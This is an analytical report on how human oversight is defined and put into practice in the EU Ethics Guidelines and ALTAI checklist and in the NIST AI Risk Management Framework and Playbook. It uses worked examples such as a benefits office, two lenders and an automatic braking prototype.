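# Human oversight in the EU Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework: can it be put into practice?

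## What the two frameworks say about human oversight

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people supervise an AI system in use and can intervene when it goes wrong. Two voluntary documents have shaped how organisations talk about it. In 2019 an expert group working for the European Commission, the executive arm of the European Union, wrote the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI. In 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards, published the AI Risk Management Framework. An organisation that adopts either document commits to some form of human oversight but gets little instruction on how to provide it.

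Suppose a benefits office uses an AI system to pick out claims for fraud checks, and its director announces that the system will run under human oversight. To operationalise that oversight, which means turning it into a procedure that one person can carry out and another can check, the office has to settle five questions. Will the caseworker who receives the flagged claim oversee the system, or will a supervisor or an outside inspector? What can that person see besides the flag? What can they do about a flag they think is wrong, or about a system that produces many such flags? Must they act before the office suspends a payment, or only after the claimant complains? What evidence can the office give outsiders that the arrangement works?

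### The European guidelines

The Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group on AI in 2018 as an independent body, and the guidelines express the group's views rather than official Commission policy. According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the group released a first draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments in an open consultation and presented the final version on 8 April 2019. The group wrote the guidelines for everyone involved in or affected by AI, including developers, companies that deploy systems, public bodies, researchers, workers and consumers. Following them is voluntary. Binding law came later with the EU AI Act, whose Article 14 covers human oversight.

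The Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and set out seven requirements for it. The first is human agency and oversight, followed by technical robustness, privacy, transparency, fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability. Section 1.1 of Chapter II covers the first requirement. It has one paragraph on oversight itself, and nearly every clause of that paragraph matters to anyone who has to apply it.

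According to the EU Ethics Guidelines, human oversight helps to keep an AI system from undermining human autonomy or causing other adverse effects. These aims are separate, because a fraud-detection system could be accurate and do little direct harm while its caseworkers stop exercising any judgement of their own. The guidelines' wording covers that situation as well as the one in which the system is wrong.

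Next come three modes of oversight, which the group offers as examples ("such as") of how an organisation may achieve it.

**Human-in-the-loop** is the capability for a person to intervene in every decision cycle of the system. Under this definition, a caseworker must be able to step in on each flagged claim but need not decide each one afresh. The group adds that in many cases such intervention is "neither possible nor desirable". It gives no reasons in that paragraph, but some are easy to think of. A system that blocks fraudulent card payments has a fraction of a second for each one, which is too little for a person to step in. A spam filter would be pointless if a person had to approve every message it sorted.

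**Human-on-the-loop** usually means that a person monitors a running system and can step in without handling each decision. The group defines it slightly differently, as the capability to intervene during the system's design, combined with monitoring of its operation. In the benefits office, staff would help decide before launch which features of a claim may count towards a flag and how suspicious a claim must look to be flagged, then watch the pattern of flags week by week. Read strictly, the definition provides for intervention only during design, and only for monitoring once the system is running. Monitoring is of limited use if the monitor can't act on a problem, so most users of the guidelines probably have the ordinary meaning in mind.

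**Human-in-command** is the widest of the three modes. People oversee the system's overall activity, including its broader economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and decide when and how to use it in any particular situation. The group says this can include deciding not to use the system in a given situation, setting how much discretion people keep while it runs, and making sure that someone can override its decisions. Deciding not to use a system is a different kind of oversight from correcting its outputs. A director who decides that the fraud system should never be used on disability claims has exercised oversight without reviewing any flags. The group also mentions the power to override after defining human-in-command, which suggests that it did not mean the modes to exclude one another. An office could give caseworkers a say over each claim, have an analyst watch the totals, and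 let its board decide whether to keep the system.

The group does not rank the modes or assign them to types of system. The European Commission likewise writes in its own summary that organisations need proper oversight mechanisms and can achieve them through any of the three modes.

The Ethics Guidelines say that oversight "may" take the form of these modes, but that public enforcers "must" have the ability to exercise oversight in line with their mandate. For the benefits office, the enforcer could be a data protection authority, an equality body or a national audit office. These overseers do not work for the organisation, and their interests may differ from its own. In practice, an inspector who arrives a year after launch can oversee only what the office has recorded, a limit the guidelines do not mention.

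The paragraph closes by saying that organisations may need oversight in varying degrees, depending on the system's area of application and potential risk, and that oversight supports other safety and control measures rather than replacing them. It adds that, other things being equal, the less oversight a person can exercise over an AI system, the more extensive the testing and the stricter the governance it needs. If the benefits office stops having caseworkers review each flag and instead checks the totals monthly, it needs more testing before launch and tighter rules afterwards. The rule doesn't specify how many additional tests make up for the loss of a reviewer, or whether there are systems for which no amount of testing would. It also applies only when other things are equal, and a riskier use may need more oversight, testing and governance at once.

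### The NIST framework and its four functions

In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress instructed NIST to write its framework. Before publishing the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), NIST issued a formal request for information, held three workshops and took public comments on a concept paper and two drafts. The framework is for organisations of any size and in any sector that design, develop, deploy or use AI systems. The landing page for NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* gives the release date as 26 January 2023 and describes the framework as "intended for voluntary use".

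NIST starts from risk and asks how an organisation should manage it, whereas the EU expert group started from ethical principles and fundamental rights and asked what a trustworthy system must be like. NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be. It does not prescribe how much risk is acceptable, so each organisation sets its own risk tolerance within the law and sector rules that apply to it.

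The NIST framework's Core divides the practical work of risk management into four functions. Govern covers an organisation's policies, lines of responsibility and culture, and NIST intends it to run through the other three. Under map, the organisation establishes what a system is for, who will use it, whom it may affect and where it could fail, and then makes a first decision on whether to go ahead. That decision is the framework's nearest counterpart to the power in the EU guidelines not to use a system. Measure covers testing and tracking the risks before deployment and regularly afterwards. Under manage, the organisation directs people and money to the worst risks and plans how to respond to incidents and recover from them.

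The functions are divided into categories and then into 72 subcategories, which are numbered outcomes such as Map 3.5. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) states that its actions "do not constitute a checklist" and are not necessarily an ordered set of steps. An organisation may apply a few subcategories or all of them. NIST suggests that most users will put the govern outcomes in place first, then move to map, and repeat the whole cycle as the system and its surroundings change. A separate Playbook, also voluntary, suggests actions for each subcategory.

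### The subcategories that bear on oversight

NIST writes each subcategory as a condition that is already met and seldom says who meets it. Only one of the 72 subcategories, Map 3.5, uses the phrase "human oversight", but nine others are closely related to human oversight.

Three of them are in the Govern function. Under Govern 2.1, an organisation documents the roles, responsibilities and lines of communication for mapping, measuring and managing AI risks, and makes them clear to individuals and teams throughout the organisation. Under Govern 2.3, executive leadership takes responsibility for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying AI. Govern 3.2 most directly concerns the overseer's work. It calls for policies and procedures that "define and differentiate" the roles and responsibilities for human-AI configurations and for oversight of AI systems. A human-AI configuration is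 NIST's term for how an organisation divides work and authority between people and an AI system. The benefits office could meet Govern 3.2 with a policy under which the system suggests and the caseworker decides, or one under which the system decides and the caseworker handles complaints, provided that the office wrote down clearly who does what.

The oversight provisions in the map function are about knowledge of the system. Under Map 2.2, the organisation documents the system's "knowledge limits", the bounds beyond which its output is unreliable, and how people may use and oversee that output. The documentation has to be detailed enough to help people make decisions and act on them. If the fraud system was trained mainly on claims from employees, with few from the self-employed, the organisation should record that under Map 2.2. Under Map 3.4, the organisation defines, assesses and documents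 processes for making sure that operators and practitioners are proficient with the system's performance and trustworthiness, and with any relevant technical standards and certifications.

Map 3.5 explicitly calls for the organisation to define, assess and document its processes for human oversight, in accordance with its own policies from the govern function. Defining a process establishes what the organisation is supposed to do, assessing it means asking whether it is any good, and documenting it allows the organisation to show it to others. But the organisation assesses the process against its own policy, so the strength of Map 3.5 in practice depends on what the organisation wrote under Govern 3.2.

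An organisation that follows Measure 2.6 regularly evaluates the system for safety risks. Before deployment, it demonstrates that the system is safe, that the remaining risk is within the organisation's tolerance, and that the system can fail safely, particularly when made to operate beyond its knowledge limits. The safety metrics should reflect reliability and robustness, real-time monitoring, and response times when the system fails. Response times are the closest the subcategories come to covering the speed of human intervention, although NIST does not specify whether a person or an automatic safeguard responds.

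The powers to intervene appear under Manage. Manage 2.4 calls for mechanisms, with assigned and understood responsibilities, to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with their intended use. The three verbs describe different degrees of intervention. A supervisor might supersede the fraud system by replacing it with a manual check, disengage it from the payment process while leaving it running, or switch it off. Under Manage 4.1, the organisation carries out a monitoring plan after deployment. The plan includes ways to capture and evaluate input from users and others, and it provides for appeal and override, decommissioning, incident response, recovery and change management. It therefore covers both the claimant who contests a result and the reviewer who changes it. Measure 3.3 adds more detail on appeals. It calls for processes through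 which users and affected communities can report problems and appeal outcomes, and for organisations to use this feedback when they evaluate the system.

### NIST's appendix on people and AI systems

The framework's two-page Appendix C explains the thinking behind these outcomes. NIST presents the material as a list of issues that "merit further consideration and research", so the appendix is background and does not add outcomes to achieve.

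NIST describes human-AI configurations that range from fully autonomous to fully manual. A system can make decisions by itself, defer a decision to a human expert, or give a human decision-maker an additional opinion. NIST accepts that some systems, such as models that improve video compression, may not require human oversight, while others may specifically require it. The expert group similarly remarks that intervention in every decision is often undesirable, but NIST goes further, because in its paragraph the group varies the degree of oversight and never mentions a system that needs none.

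The rest of the appendix covers how people and systems work together. People carry their own biases into the design and use of AI, and an opaque system can make those biases worse. In some conditions, such as tasks that rely on perceptual judgement, the AI can amplify human bias until the joint decisions are more biased than those either would have made alone. Organisations that take this variation into account when they build their teams can get the opposite result, with people and AI making up for each other's weaknesses. People also interpret the same output or explanation differently, depending on their preferences, traits and skills. How adding a person affects the quality of a process therefore depends on the task, the person and the way the system presents its results, and an organisation would have to find out what the effect is in its own case.

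### A revision in progress

NIST is revising version 1.0, which is still the current text. The agency had planned a formal review by 2028 but began the work earlier for political reasons. A notice above NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) refers to the AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, in which the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The instruction does not mention human oversight. As of early December 2026 no draft of the revised framework appears to be public, so people outside the agency cannot check whether the oversight wording will change.

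Govern 3.2, the subcategory on human-AI configurations and oversight roles, may at least move, because the heading of its category gives priority to "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility processes". NIST can hardly carry out its instruction without changing that heading. It could keep Govern 3.2 word for word under a new heading, renumber it or rewrite it. Whichever it chooses, organisations that have tied their internal policies to the present numbering may have some relabelling to do.

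NIST is also preparing a profile for critical infrastructure, and published a concept note on 7 April 2026. A profile adapts the framework to a particular sector or use. *NIST to Develop of Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a notice from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), gives examples that include compliance-monitoring systems with human-in-the-loop oversight and systems that alert human supervisors while degrading gracefully under adverse conditions. The profile is separate from the revision and may cover oversight in more detail, since its readers run power grids and water plants. *AI by any other name?*, by the attorney Jennifer Dickey, describes an executive order of 29 September 2026 that directs federal agencies to use "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence" in their non-statutory documents. The order keeps the existing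 legal definition and does not require agencies to rewrite older texts.

### Which of the five questions each framework answers

The expert group names only one kind of overseer, the public enforcer. Inside the organisation it describes capabilities without saying who holds them, so the human in the loop could be a clerk, an engineer or a board member. NIST is more specific about senior roles. Its framework makes executives responsible for decisions about risk, and Appendix A assigns "governance and oversight" to management, senior leadership and the board of directors. Oversight in this sense means running the organisation responsibly, which is a different job from watching a system's output. NIST places that second job under operation and monitoring. It lists system operators, domain experts, compliance experts, auditors and several other groups for this work without choosing among them,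 so the benefits office would still have to name its overseer.

Both texts say more about what an overseer can see, although much of the European guidance is outside the paragraph on oversight. Under the transparency requirement, people must be told about a system's capabilities and limitations, and explanations should suit the recipient. The text on human agency adds that users should get the knowledge and tools to understand a system to a satisfactory degree and, where possible, to challenge it. In the NIST framework, Map 2.2 covers knowledge limits, and the discussion of transparency raises the question of how a human operator learns that the system has caused, or may cause, an adverse outcome. The organisation still has to decide whether the caseworker sees a score, a list of reasons, the original claim or all of them, and how much time the caseworker has to read them.

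Of the questions about oversight, the two frameworks answer most fully what powers it involves. Together they cover intervening in a single decision, overriding it, monitoring, replacing or disconnecting a system, shutting it down, and declining to use it. Neither specifies who should hold each power. An office where the caseworker can cancel a flag but only the director can stop the system fits both frameworks, as does one where any caseworker can stop it.

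The frameworks specify much less about when someone must act. The European paragraph sets no deadline and no trigger. Under technical robustness, the Guidelines ask for a fallback plan and mention as one option a system that asks for a human operator before it continues, which at least specifies when the human steps in. NIST gives two triggers. The first, in Manage 2.4, is performance or outcomes inconsistent with intended use. The second, in the framework's opening part, applies when a system is already doing severe harm, is about to have significant negative effects or carries a catastrophic risk. The organisation should then halt development and deployment safely, and resume only once the risks are sufficiently controlled. Neither trigger has a threshold, so the benefits office would have to decide how many wrong flags count as performance inconsistent with intended use, and how quickly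 a supervisor must respond once that number is reached.

The European oversight paragraph gives less detail on how an organisation shows that its oversight works than on any of the other four questions. It requires testing of the AI system but not of the person overseeing it. The group does ask for auditability under accountability, and the guidelines end with an assessment list, which the group turned into a self-assessment checklist in 2020. NIST offers organisations more guidance. It calls for regular assessment of whether existing controls are effective (Measure 1.2), involving independent assessors or internal experts who did not build the system (Measure 1.3), and it includes metrics for human-AI configurations among the things to track. A human reviewer is a control in this sense, so an organisation could test its reviewers under these headings, though NIST does not say so explicitly.

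NIST discusses evidence about the reviewers themselves at the end of Appendix C. It writes that the degree to which people have the power and incentive to challenge AI output needs further study, and that data on how often and why people overrule deployed systems "may be useful to collect and analyze". The override rate measures how often, as the share of a system's outputs that human reviewers change or reject. NIST doesn't request this rate by name in any of the 72 subcategories, and it sets no level that would count as too low or too high.

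## The EU expert group's own checklist

The paragraph on oversight in the Ethics Guidelines describes what an organisation should be able to do, but not how to check that it can. In Chapter III, the expert group rewrote each of its seven requirements as questions for an organisation to ask about its own system. It published these questions as a pilot version in April 2019 and replaced them in July 2020 with the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI). No other attempt to put the guidelines into practice is as close to them, because the same people wrote the guidelines and the list.

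### The pilot and what it changed

Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group at the Commission, recounts in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that members had planned to try the questions on a few real systems before releasing the list. The Commission had given them nine months for the whole document and they ran out of time, so they proposed a public pilot instead. They had agreed on requirements for all AI systems, but did not think that one set of practical steps could suit every system.

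The pilot ran from 26 June to 1 December 2019. Organisations could answer an online survey, give an in-depth interview or post comments on the European AI Alliance, the Commission's discussion forum. The European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*, a web page announcing the final version, reports over 350 participants. DataEthics' *New assessment list for trustworthy AI* adds that fifty selected companies gave interviews, and that technical and non-technical respondents had separate questionnaires.

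According to the group's website, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, participants complained about the list's feasibility, content, structure, and relation to existing rules and good practice. In response, the group shortened the list, made its wording consistent, cut overlapping questions and let users skip some of the others. It also separated legal obligations from recommendations and used fewer adjectives that were open to interpretation. Most of these changes make the list easier to fill in, but only the cut in vague adjectives has much effect on whether two organisations mean the same thing by the same answer.

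### The oversight questions, before and after

*From P4 medicine to P5 medicine*, a paper on AI tools for hospitals, counts 63 questions in the final list. Five of them come under human oversight:

1. Is the system self-learning or autonomous, and does a human in the loop, on the loop or in command oversee it?
2. Have these people had specific training in how to exercise oversight?
3. Has the organisation set up ways to detect and respond to undesirable adverse effects on the user or on the person the system is applied to?
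4. Is there a stop button, or a procedure to abort an operation safely when needed?
5. Has the organisation taken specific oversight and control measures to reflect the system's self-learning or autonomous nature?

The question about training is new, but in other respects the 2019 version was more demanding. In 2019 the group asked who the "human in control" was, and at what moments or with what tools that person could intervene. The final list replaces those questions with a choice among the three modes, so an organisation can complete the section without naming anyone. The group also dropped a follow-up to the question about the stop button, on whether the procedure aborts the process entirely, aborts part of it or hands control to a person. A hospital would presumably want to know which of the three will happen before anyone presses the button. In the 2019 question on detection, the mechanisms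 were meant to show "whether something could go wrong", which includes faults that have not yet hurt anyone. The 2020 wording is clearer but covers only adverse effects on people.

The shorter list therefore leaves open most of what the benefits office in the previous section had to decide. It covers the mode of oversight but not who the overseer is. None of the five questions covers what the overseer can see, though the transparency section has one on whether the organisation explained the system's decisions to users. The only power the group names is stopping, and the only timing it gives is "when needed". As proof, an organisation reports that training took place and that a button exists, but it does not have to report whether the training worked or whether anyone has used the button.

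### How the web tool produces a score

Barry O'Sullivan's team at the Insight Centre for Data Analytics in Cork built the online version of the checklist as a prototype, according to *The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham, 2023). The expert group recommends that an organisation first assess the system's effect on fundamental rights, a separate exercise that the tool does not score. In *How to complete ALTAI*, the group advises filling in the list as a team that includes developers, lawyers, managers and the front-line staff who will work with the system.

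In the ALTAI tool, questions on a white background ask for a description of the system, answers to blue questions feed into recommendations, and red text shows where the organisation rates itself. At the end of each of the seven sections, the organisation gives itself a grade from 0 to 4. *ALTAI Tool for Assessing AI-Based Technologies* (Rajamäki, Gioulekas and colleagues, 2023) labels these grades non-existing, completely inadequate, almost adequate, adequate and fully adequate. The tool then draws a spider diagram with one axis per requirement and prints a list of recommendations. Radclyffe and colleagues point out that users cannot see how much each question counts towards the result, or what the tool does with answers typed as text.

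The instructions say that the group's members do not guarantee that a system assessed with ALTAI meets the seven requirements. The results are confidential and go only to the organisation. Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, noted in 2020 that the list was not mandatory and had no certification scheme. A customer or an inspector who wanted to rely on a good score would have to ask for the reasoning behind it.

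### Two lenders with the same answers

Suppose two lenders, Alder and Birch, buy the same loan-scoring system. It gives every application a score and a recommendation to lend or refuse, and a loan officer makes the decision. Both lenders answer the five oversight questions truthfully, choosing "human-in-the-loop" for the first and "yes" for the other four.

| Question | Evidence behind Alder's answer | Evidence behind Birch's answer |
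|---|---|---|
| Mode of oversight | Officers read the full application beside the score, spend up to 20 minutes on each refusal and write down why they agree or disagree. | Officers see the score and a "confirm" button. They can open the application in another window. Each handles 240 cases in an eight-hour day. |
| Training | A two-day course uses past applications, including some that the system scored badly, and ends with a test. | A half-hour video explains the software and spends two minutes on how to change a recommendation. |
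| Detection and response | An analyst compares refusals and defaults across groups of applicants each month and can order a review. | Customer service reads a complaints mailbox and forwards what looks serious. |
| Stop procedure | A credit manager can move all applications to manual assessment within an hour. Staff rehearse this twice a year. | The contract allows Birch to ask the supplier to suspend the system. Nobody has tried. |
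| Measures for self-learning | Staff test each retrained version on old cases and can restore the previous one. | The system logs the date of each retraining. |

Birch's officers have two minutes per case, but they still count as humans in the loop because they can change each result. Both lenders might then grade themselves "adequate". The scores could even come out the wrong way round, because Alder's staff have spent two days looking at the system's mistakes and may settle on a 2, while Birch's staff have seen few of them and may choose a 4.

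Better evidence would separate the two. *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care* pairs ALTAI's requirements with documents that could support an answer. For oversight, its list includes on-screen controls for overruling the system, calibrated displays of the system's confidence, escalation policies and training materials. Birch could produce some of these too, since it has an on-screen control and a video. An assessor would learn more from records of use, such as which recommendations officers changed, whether they were right to, and how long the last rehearsal of the stop procedure took. The override rate would not be enough, because a rate of one in a hundred could mean that the system is excellent or that officers have stopped reading.

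Birch might still learn something from the exercise. If its loan officers took part, as the instructions recommend, one of them would probably mention the two minutes. *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self assessment* (2020) says organisations will get the most out of the list through "active engagement with the questions it raises". That benefit depends on whom Birch invites and whether anyone with authority wants to hear what they say.

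### A braking system and its overseers

The most detailed published application of the list is *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (Borg, Bronson and colleagues, 2021), which works through the whole list for SMIRK, a research prototype that automatically brakes a car for pedestrians. No company was selling SMIRK, so the team invented a supplier, Company X, and answered on its behalf. Two members of the team drafted the answers from the project's documents, two others revised the draft with ethics in mind, and four engineers from industry then checked it.

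When SMIRK's radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, SMIRK passes a camera image to a neural network. If the network recognises a pedestrian, the car brakes. A separate component, the safety cage, rejects images that differ too much from the network's training images. When this happens, SMIRK prompts the driver to take over.

Borg and colleagues classed this as human-on-the-loop because SMIRK brakes without asking the driver for input or approval. They also found no procedure for aborting SMIRK's decision to brake. From these two answers they concluded that the developers at Company X needed proper training in exercising oversight. The overseers are therefore engineers who are not in the car. This is hard to avoid when there are four seconds or less to react, but it means that they can't intervene while SMIRK is braking and can only improve the next version.

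The team learned more from the question about detection and response. They had planned four versions of SMIRK. The first two have no network connection, so Company X would not learn of mistakes on the road. The third sends camera images, radar data and SMIRK's decisions back to the company for study, and the fourth also retrains the neural network in each car every night. Even these two versions detect some errors better than others. When SMIRK misses a pedestrian, the driver brakes or there is a collision, and either leaves a trace in the data. When SMIRK brakes for nothing, its own data does not reveal the mistake, so the company needs the driver to report it, for instance with a feedback button. The list thus led the team to a real weakness, because an earlier hazard analysis had ranked needless braking as the main danger. The car behind may not stop in time.

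The team could not answer some questions from a supplier's position. For example, drivers may rely on SMIRK too much unless they know when it is ready to act. A dashboard light could show them, but the car maker designs the dashboard. The team set aside the questions about accessibility and about people forming attachments to an AI system, and judged the whole section on society and the environment too broad for a braking system. The paper's discussion of oversight has no separate answer to the fifth question, on self-learning, although one version of SMIRK retrains itself nightly.

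Borg and colleagues concluded that a version of SMIRK could comply with ALTAI. Because the supplier was fictional and the product unfinished, their answers describe intentions, and nobody tested whether trained developers would notice a fault. They recommended that ALTAI have separate lists for a system's concept, development and operation, industry-specific versions, and a better structure. They found that some questions on accountability still repeated those on robustness and transparency after a revision meant to remove such overlaps.

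### Later uses of the list

Rajamäki and colleagues used the web tool on three trials within SHAPES, an EU-funded project on technology for older people. Two of the trials, on physical rehabilitation at home and cross-border exchange of health data, received recommendations about oversight, which were to avoid over-reliance on the system, prevent unintended effects on people's autonomy and train whoever monitors its decisions. The project's partners called the tool reliable and easy to use. But only one person filled it in for each trial, so the study cannot show whether a colleague would have given the same grades.

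Other teams' scores were hard to interpret. In *Augmented intelligence with voice assistance and automated machine learning in Industry 5.0*, a multidisciplinary team assessed a voice assistant for industry. The assistant scored lower on human agency and oversight than on most other requirements, yet the assessment tool made no recommendation for improving it. *Trustworthy Data-driven Chronological Age Estimation from Panoramic Dental Images* (2026) describes AgeX, a system that estimates a person's age from dental X-rays. Human agency and oversight was its weakest requirement, at 3.66. The paper comments that AgeX only assists dental experts, who make the decisions. Under the guidelines, that arrangement should give people a great deal of control. The questions may fit advisory tools badly, or the assessors may have been strict with themselves, but we can't tell which from the score.

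Prégent and Grinbaum (2026), in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, use the list for teaching. Between April and October 2026 they ran eleven training sessions for 432 people, of whom 250 were engineering students at a single event. Participants identify the ethical problems in a project, match them to ALTAI's requirements and then choose practical measures from a catalogue. Academic and industrial partners developed the catalogue from six European use cases, and 18 of its measures concern oversight. Several are stricter than ALTAI's own questions. One requires oversight to involve "active review, validation, or challenge of system outputs", which Birch would struggle to claim. Another has the system stop or pass the matter to a person at thresholds set in advance, though the organisation still has to choose them.

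One exercise describes a fictional self-driving taxi service whose remote operators can redirect or stop its cars. A taxi picking up a patient blocks a hospital entrance as an ambulance arrives, and an operator moves it after two minutes. The company could truthfully answer "yes" to ALTAI's question about a stop procedure, but its answer would not include the two-minute delay.

Prégent and Grinbaum also noticed that people with legal training tended to start with privacy and discrimination, while many engineers started with technical robustness. An issue that one participant filed under non-discrimination could end up under oversight after discussion. They consider this disagreement useful in a classroom, but they collected only informal feedback and did not measure what participants learned. If people disagree in the same way when companies assess themselves, a score for oversight will depend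 partly on the assessors' professions.

### Whether a checklist can bind or measure

Brent Mittelstadt, in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), argued that principles work tolerably well in medicine because doctors share an aim and a duty to the patient, and have a long professional history, tested methods for turning principles into practice, and bodies that can hold them to account. AI developers have little of this. According to Prégent and Grinbaum, Mittelstadt also objected that no fixed set of questions can replace ethical judgement, because what a requirement means depends on the context. Later critics added that people who finish a checklist tend to believe they have complied. Prégent and Grinbaum answer that their trainers make participants debate each choice. That is a fair defence of a three-hour workshop, but it doesn't apply to a compliance officer who fills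 in the web form alone.

Much work has addressed one of the gaps Mittelstadt identified, the lack of methods. In *Guidelines for the Ethical Development of AI and Big Data Systems*, Brey, Lundgren and colleagues rewrote the expert group's requirements for SHERPA, another EU-funded project. They distinguish four levels, from abstract values down to specific actions, and attach requirements to the stages of a software project. At the first stage, for example, the team compares the business objectives with the ethical requirements and ends the project if they are incompatible. They also moved human oversight from the first requirement to accountability, beside auditing and redress. They considered the result ready for ethics officers and managers but perhaps not for developers, who would first need training and assigned responsibilities.

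Radclyffe and colleagues compare self-assessment to marking one's own homework, a further problem that more detailed guidance does not remove. They add that ALTAI ignores how risky a system is, so software for allocating airline seats faces the same standard as software for flying the aircraft. They nevertheless praise ALTAI for reducing an organisation's governance to a number, and suggest that after a failure, an organisation with a high score could say it had done everything reasonably expected of it. For oversight, at least, the score records the organisation's opinion of itself, and the possibility of using it as a defence gives the organisation a reason to score itself generously.

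The alternative is to test whether overseers catch the system's errors. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) contrasts such experiments with checklist items, such as whether a stop button exists. Experiments are far more expensive, but Birch could not pass one with a video and a mailbox. One reason to accept the expense is a warning from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) that merely including a human is unlikely to prevent wrongful or harmful outcomes. This is often because the organisation has implemented the oversight badly or the human lacks control over the system.

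Smuha defends the guidelines against the complaint that they do not bind anyone. The Commission had asked for voluntary guidance, and an expert group has no power to make law, so critics who wanted binding rules were addressing the wrong body. Smuha thinks that ethics and law are both needed and that neither is enough alone. In June 2019 the group also published policy recommendations urging the EU to consider mandatory traceability, auditability and advance oversight for AI systems with a significant impact on people's lives. As the group's former coordinator, Smuha was defending work she had taken part in, but events have supported her on this point, since the EU AI Act now makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems.

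The defence does not answer the objection about measurement. A law can require Birch to answer the five questions and punish it for lying, but Birch's answers were true. To distinguish Birch from Alder, the law or a technical standard would have to specify how long an officer needs for each application, what the officer must see, and what record would show that the review had made a difference.

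## NIST's Playbook and a company's rules

NIST gives more detailed advice in the AI RMF Playbook, a companion website to its framework. For each of the framework's 72 subcategories, the agency explains the outcome, suggests actions based on best practices and research, lists questions whose answers an organisation can record, and adds further reading. An inspector trying to tell Alder from Birch would find some help there, but the Playbook sets no minimum time per case and no score that a reviewer has to reach.

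NIST invites organisations to borrow "as many – or as few" of the Playbook's suggestions as suit them. It planned to update the Playbook about twice a year, but the next update will now come only after NIST has revised the framework.

### Roles, tests and shutdowns

NIST's *Govern* page suggests eight actions for Govern 3.2, the subcategory on human-AI configurations and oversight roles. All eight begin with the word "Establish", and six call for policies. The most practical advice is to separate the people who use or operate a system from the people who oversee it, and to set proficiency standards and training for both roles. In the benefits office, a caseworker who acts on flags all day uses the system, and a team leader who checks a sample of the caseworker's decisions oversees it. The caseworker needs to recognise a bad flag, while the team leader needs to notice when bad flags are becoming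 common or when a caseworker has stopped looking for them.

One of the eight actions defines human-AI configurations more narrowly than the framework itself. It describes them as arrangements that treat AI systems as members of mainly human teams, while the framework uses the term for everything from fully manual to fully autonomous work. Under the narrower definition, a system that decides alone would need no policy under this action, although it probably needs one most. The Playbook's page on the map function returns to the wider definition, so the narrow one is more likely loose drafting than a change in NIST's position.

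An office that followed the entry's actions and answered its documentation questions would have on file a policy on roles, a proficiency standard for each role, training records, and a log of problems from dividing work between people and the system. One question is how the organisation assesses whether staff have the skills, training, resources and knowledge for their responsibilities. "Resources" could include enough time to read a claim, but NIST doesn't specify this.

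In its *Map* page entry on oversight processes (Map 3.5), NIST calls it vitally important to evaluate how well oversight procedures work before a system is used in a high-stakes setting. It suggests listing the system features that need oversight, writing training materials that cover known limitations, and including relevant staff in tests under conditions similar to deployment. It also suggests evaluating the oversight practices "for validity and reliability" and retesting them after extensive changes.

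NIST does not explain what "valid" and "reliable" mean for oversight. In testing generally, a valid measure captures what it is supposed to measure, and a reliable one gives consistent results. The benefits office could add some wrong flags to a caseworker's queue, count how many the caseworker cancels, then give the same claims to a colleague and compare the results. This would come much closer to evidence that oversight works than anything in the European checklist.

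The documentation questions for Map 3.5 are weaker than the actions. Three of the four concern roles, skills and training, and the fourth concerns how the AI system is tested. An office could answer all four without recording whether its caseworkers caught the flags that the system got wrong. NIST evidently knew of doubts about whether written oversight policies work in practice, since its reading list for this entry includes Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*.

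NIST's *Manage* page adds several triggers to the one the framework gives in Manage 2.4, which covers replacing, disconnecting or switching off a system. An organisation may need to act when a system reaches the end of its life, when risks exceed the organisation's thresholds, when the organisation lacks the capacity to fix a problem, when the available fixes would not satisfy the law or accepted norms, or when monitoring reveals an approaching risk that nobody can fix in time. The last would apply if the benefits office found a fault on Monday, could not repair it before Friday's payments, and expected the system to stop some of them wrongly.

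Following this entry would produce the most complete records. NIST suggests a backup system or procedure, thresholds for switching off, a review of root causes after each shutdown, preserving material for regulators and courts, and criteria for putting a repaired system back into use. An inspector could use those records to compare the date when wrong flags passed the threshold with the date when somebody acted. Here too, the documentation questions cover less than the suggested actions. They address responsibilities, testing and procedures for retiring a system, but the office could answer them without stating its threshold or how long a shutdown takes.

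### Generative AI, ISO/IEC 42001 and critical infrastructure

In 2024 NIST published a Generative AI Profile for systems that produce text, images and other content. *Human Oversight for Generative AI*, a commentary on the profile, discusses its actions for Govern 3.2. One calls for an acceptable use policy that covers chatbots and decision support and defines the kinds of request a system should refuse. The Playbook covers who monitors a system in much more detail than what people may ask it to do. A rule on refusals also works when nobody is monitoring the system. The commentary recommends that the policy list approved tasks, restricted information, required reviews and the events that require referral to someone more senior. It also recommends a map of who owns the system at each stage of its life and what evidence each owner must give the next.

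NIST has also matched its subcategories to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for the policies and procedures with which an organisation manages AI. Auditors can certify an organisation against that standard. NIST's crosswalk, a table that sets the two texts side by side, uses the standard's final draft. It pairs Govern 1.5, which calls for regular review of risk management by people with defined roles, with clauses on risk assessment, risk treatment and impact assessment. It pairs Govern 1.6, on keeping an inventory of AI systems, with five entries on documenting resources, including human resources. The crosswalk does not make either text stricter, but a company preparing for an ISO audit can save paperwork by using it to see which of its documents might also serve a NIST outcome.

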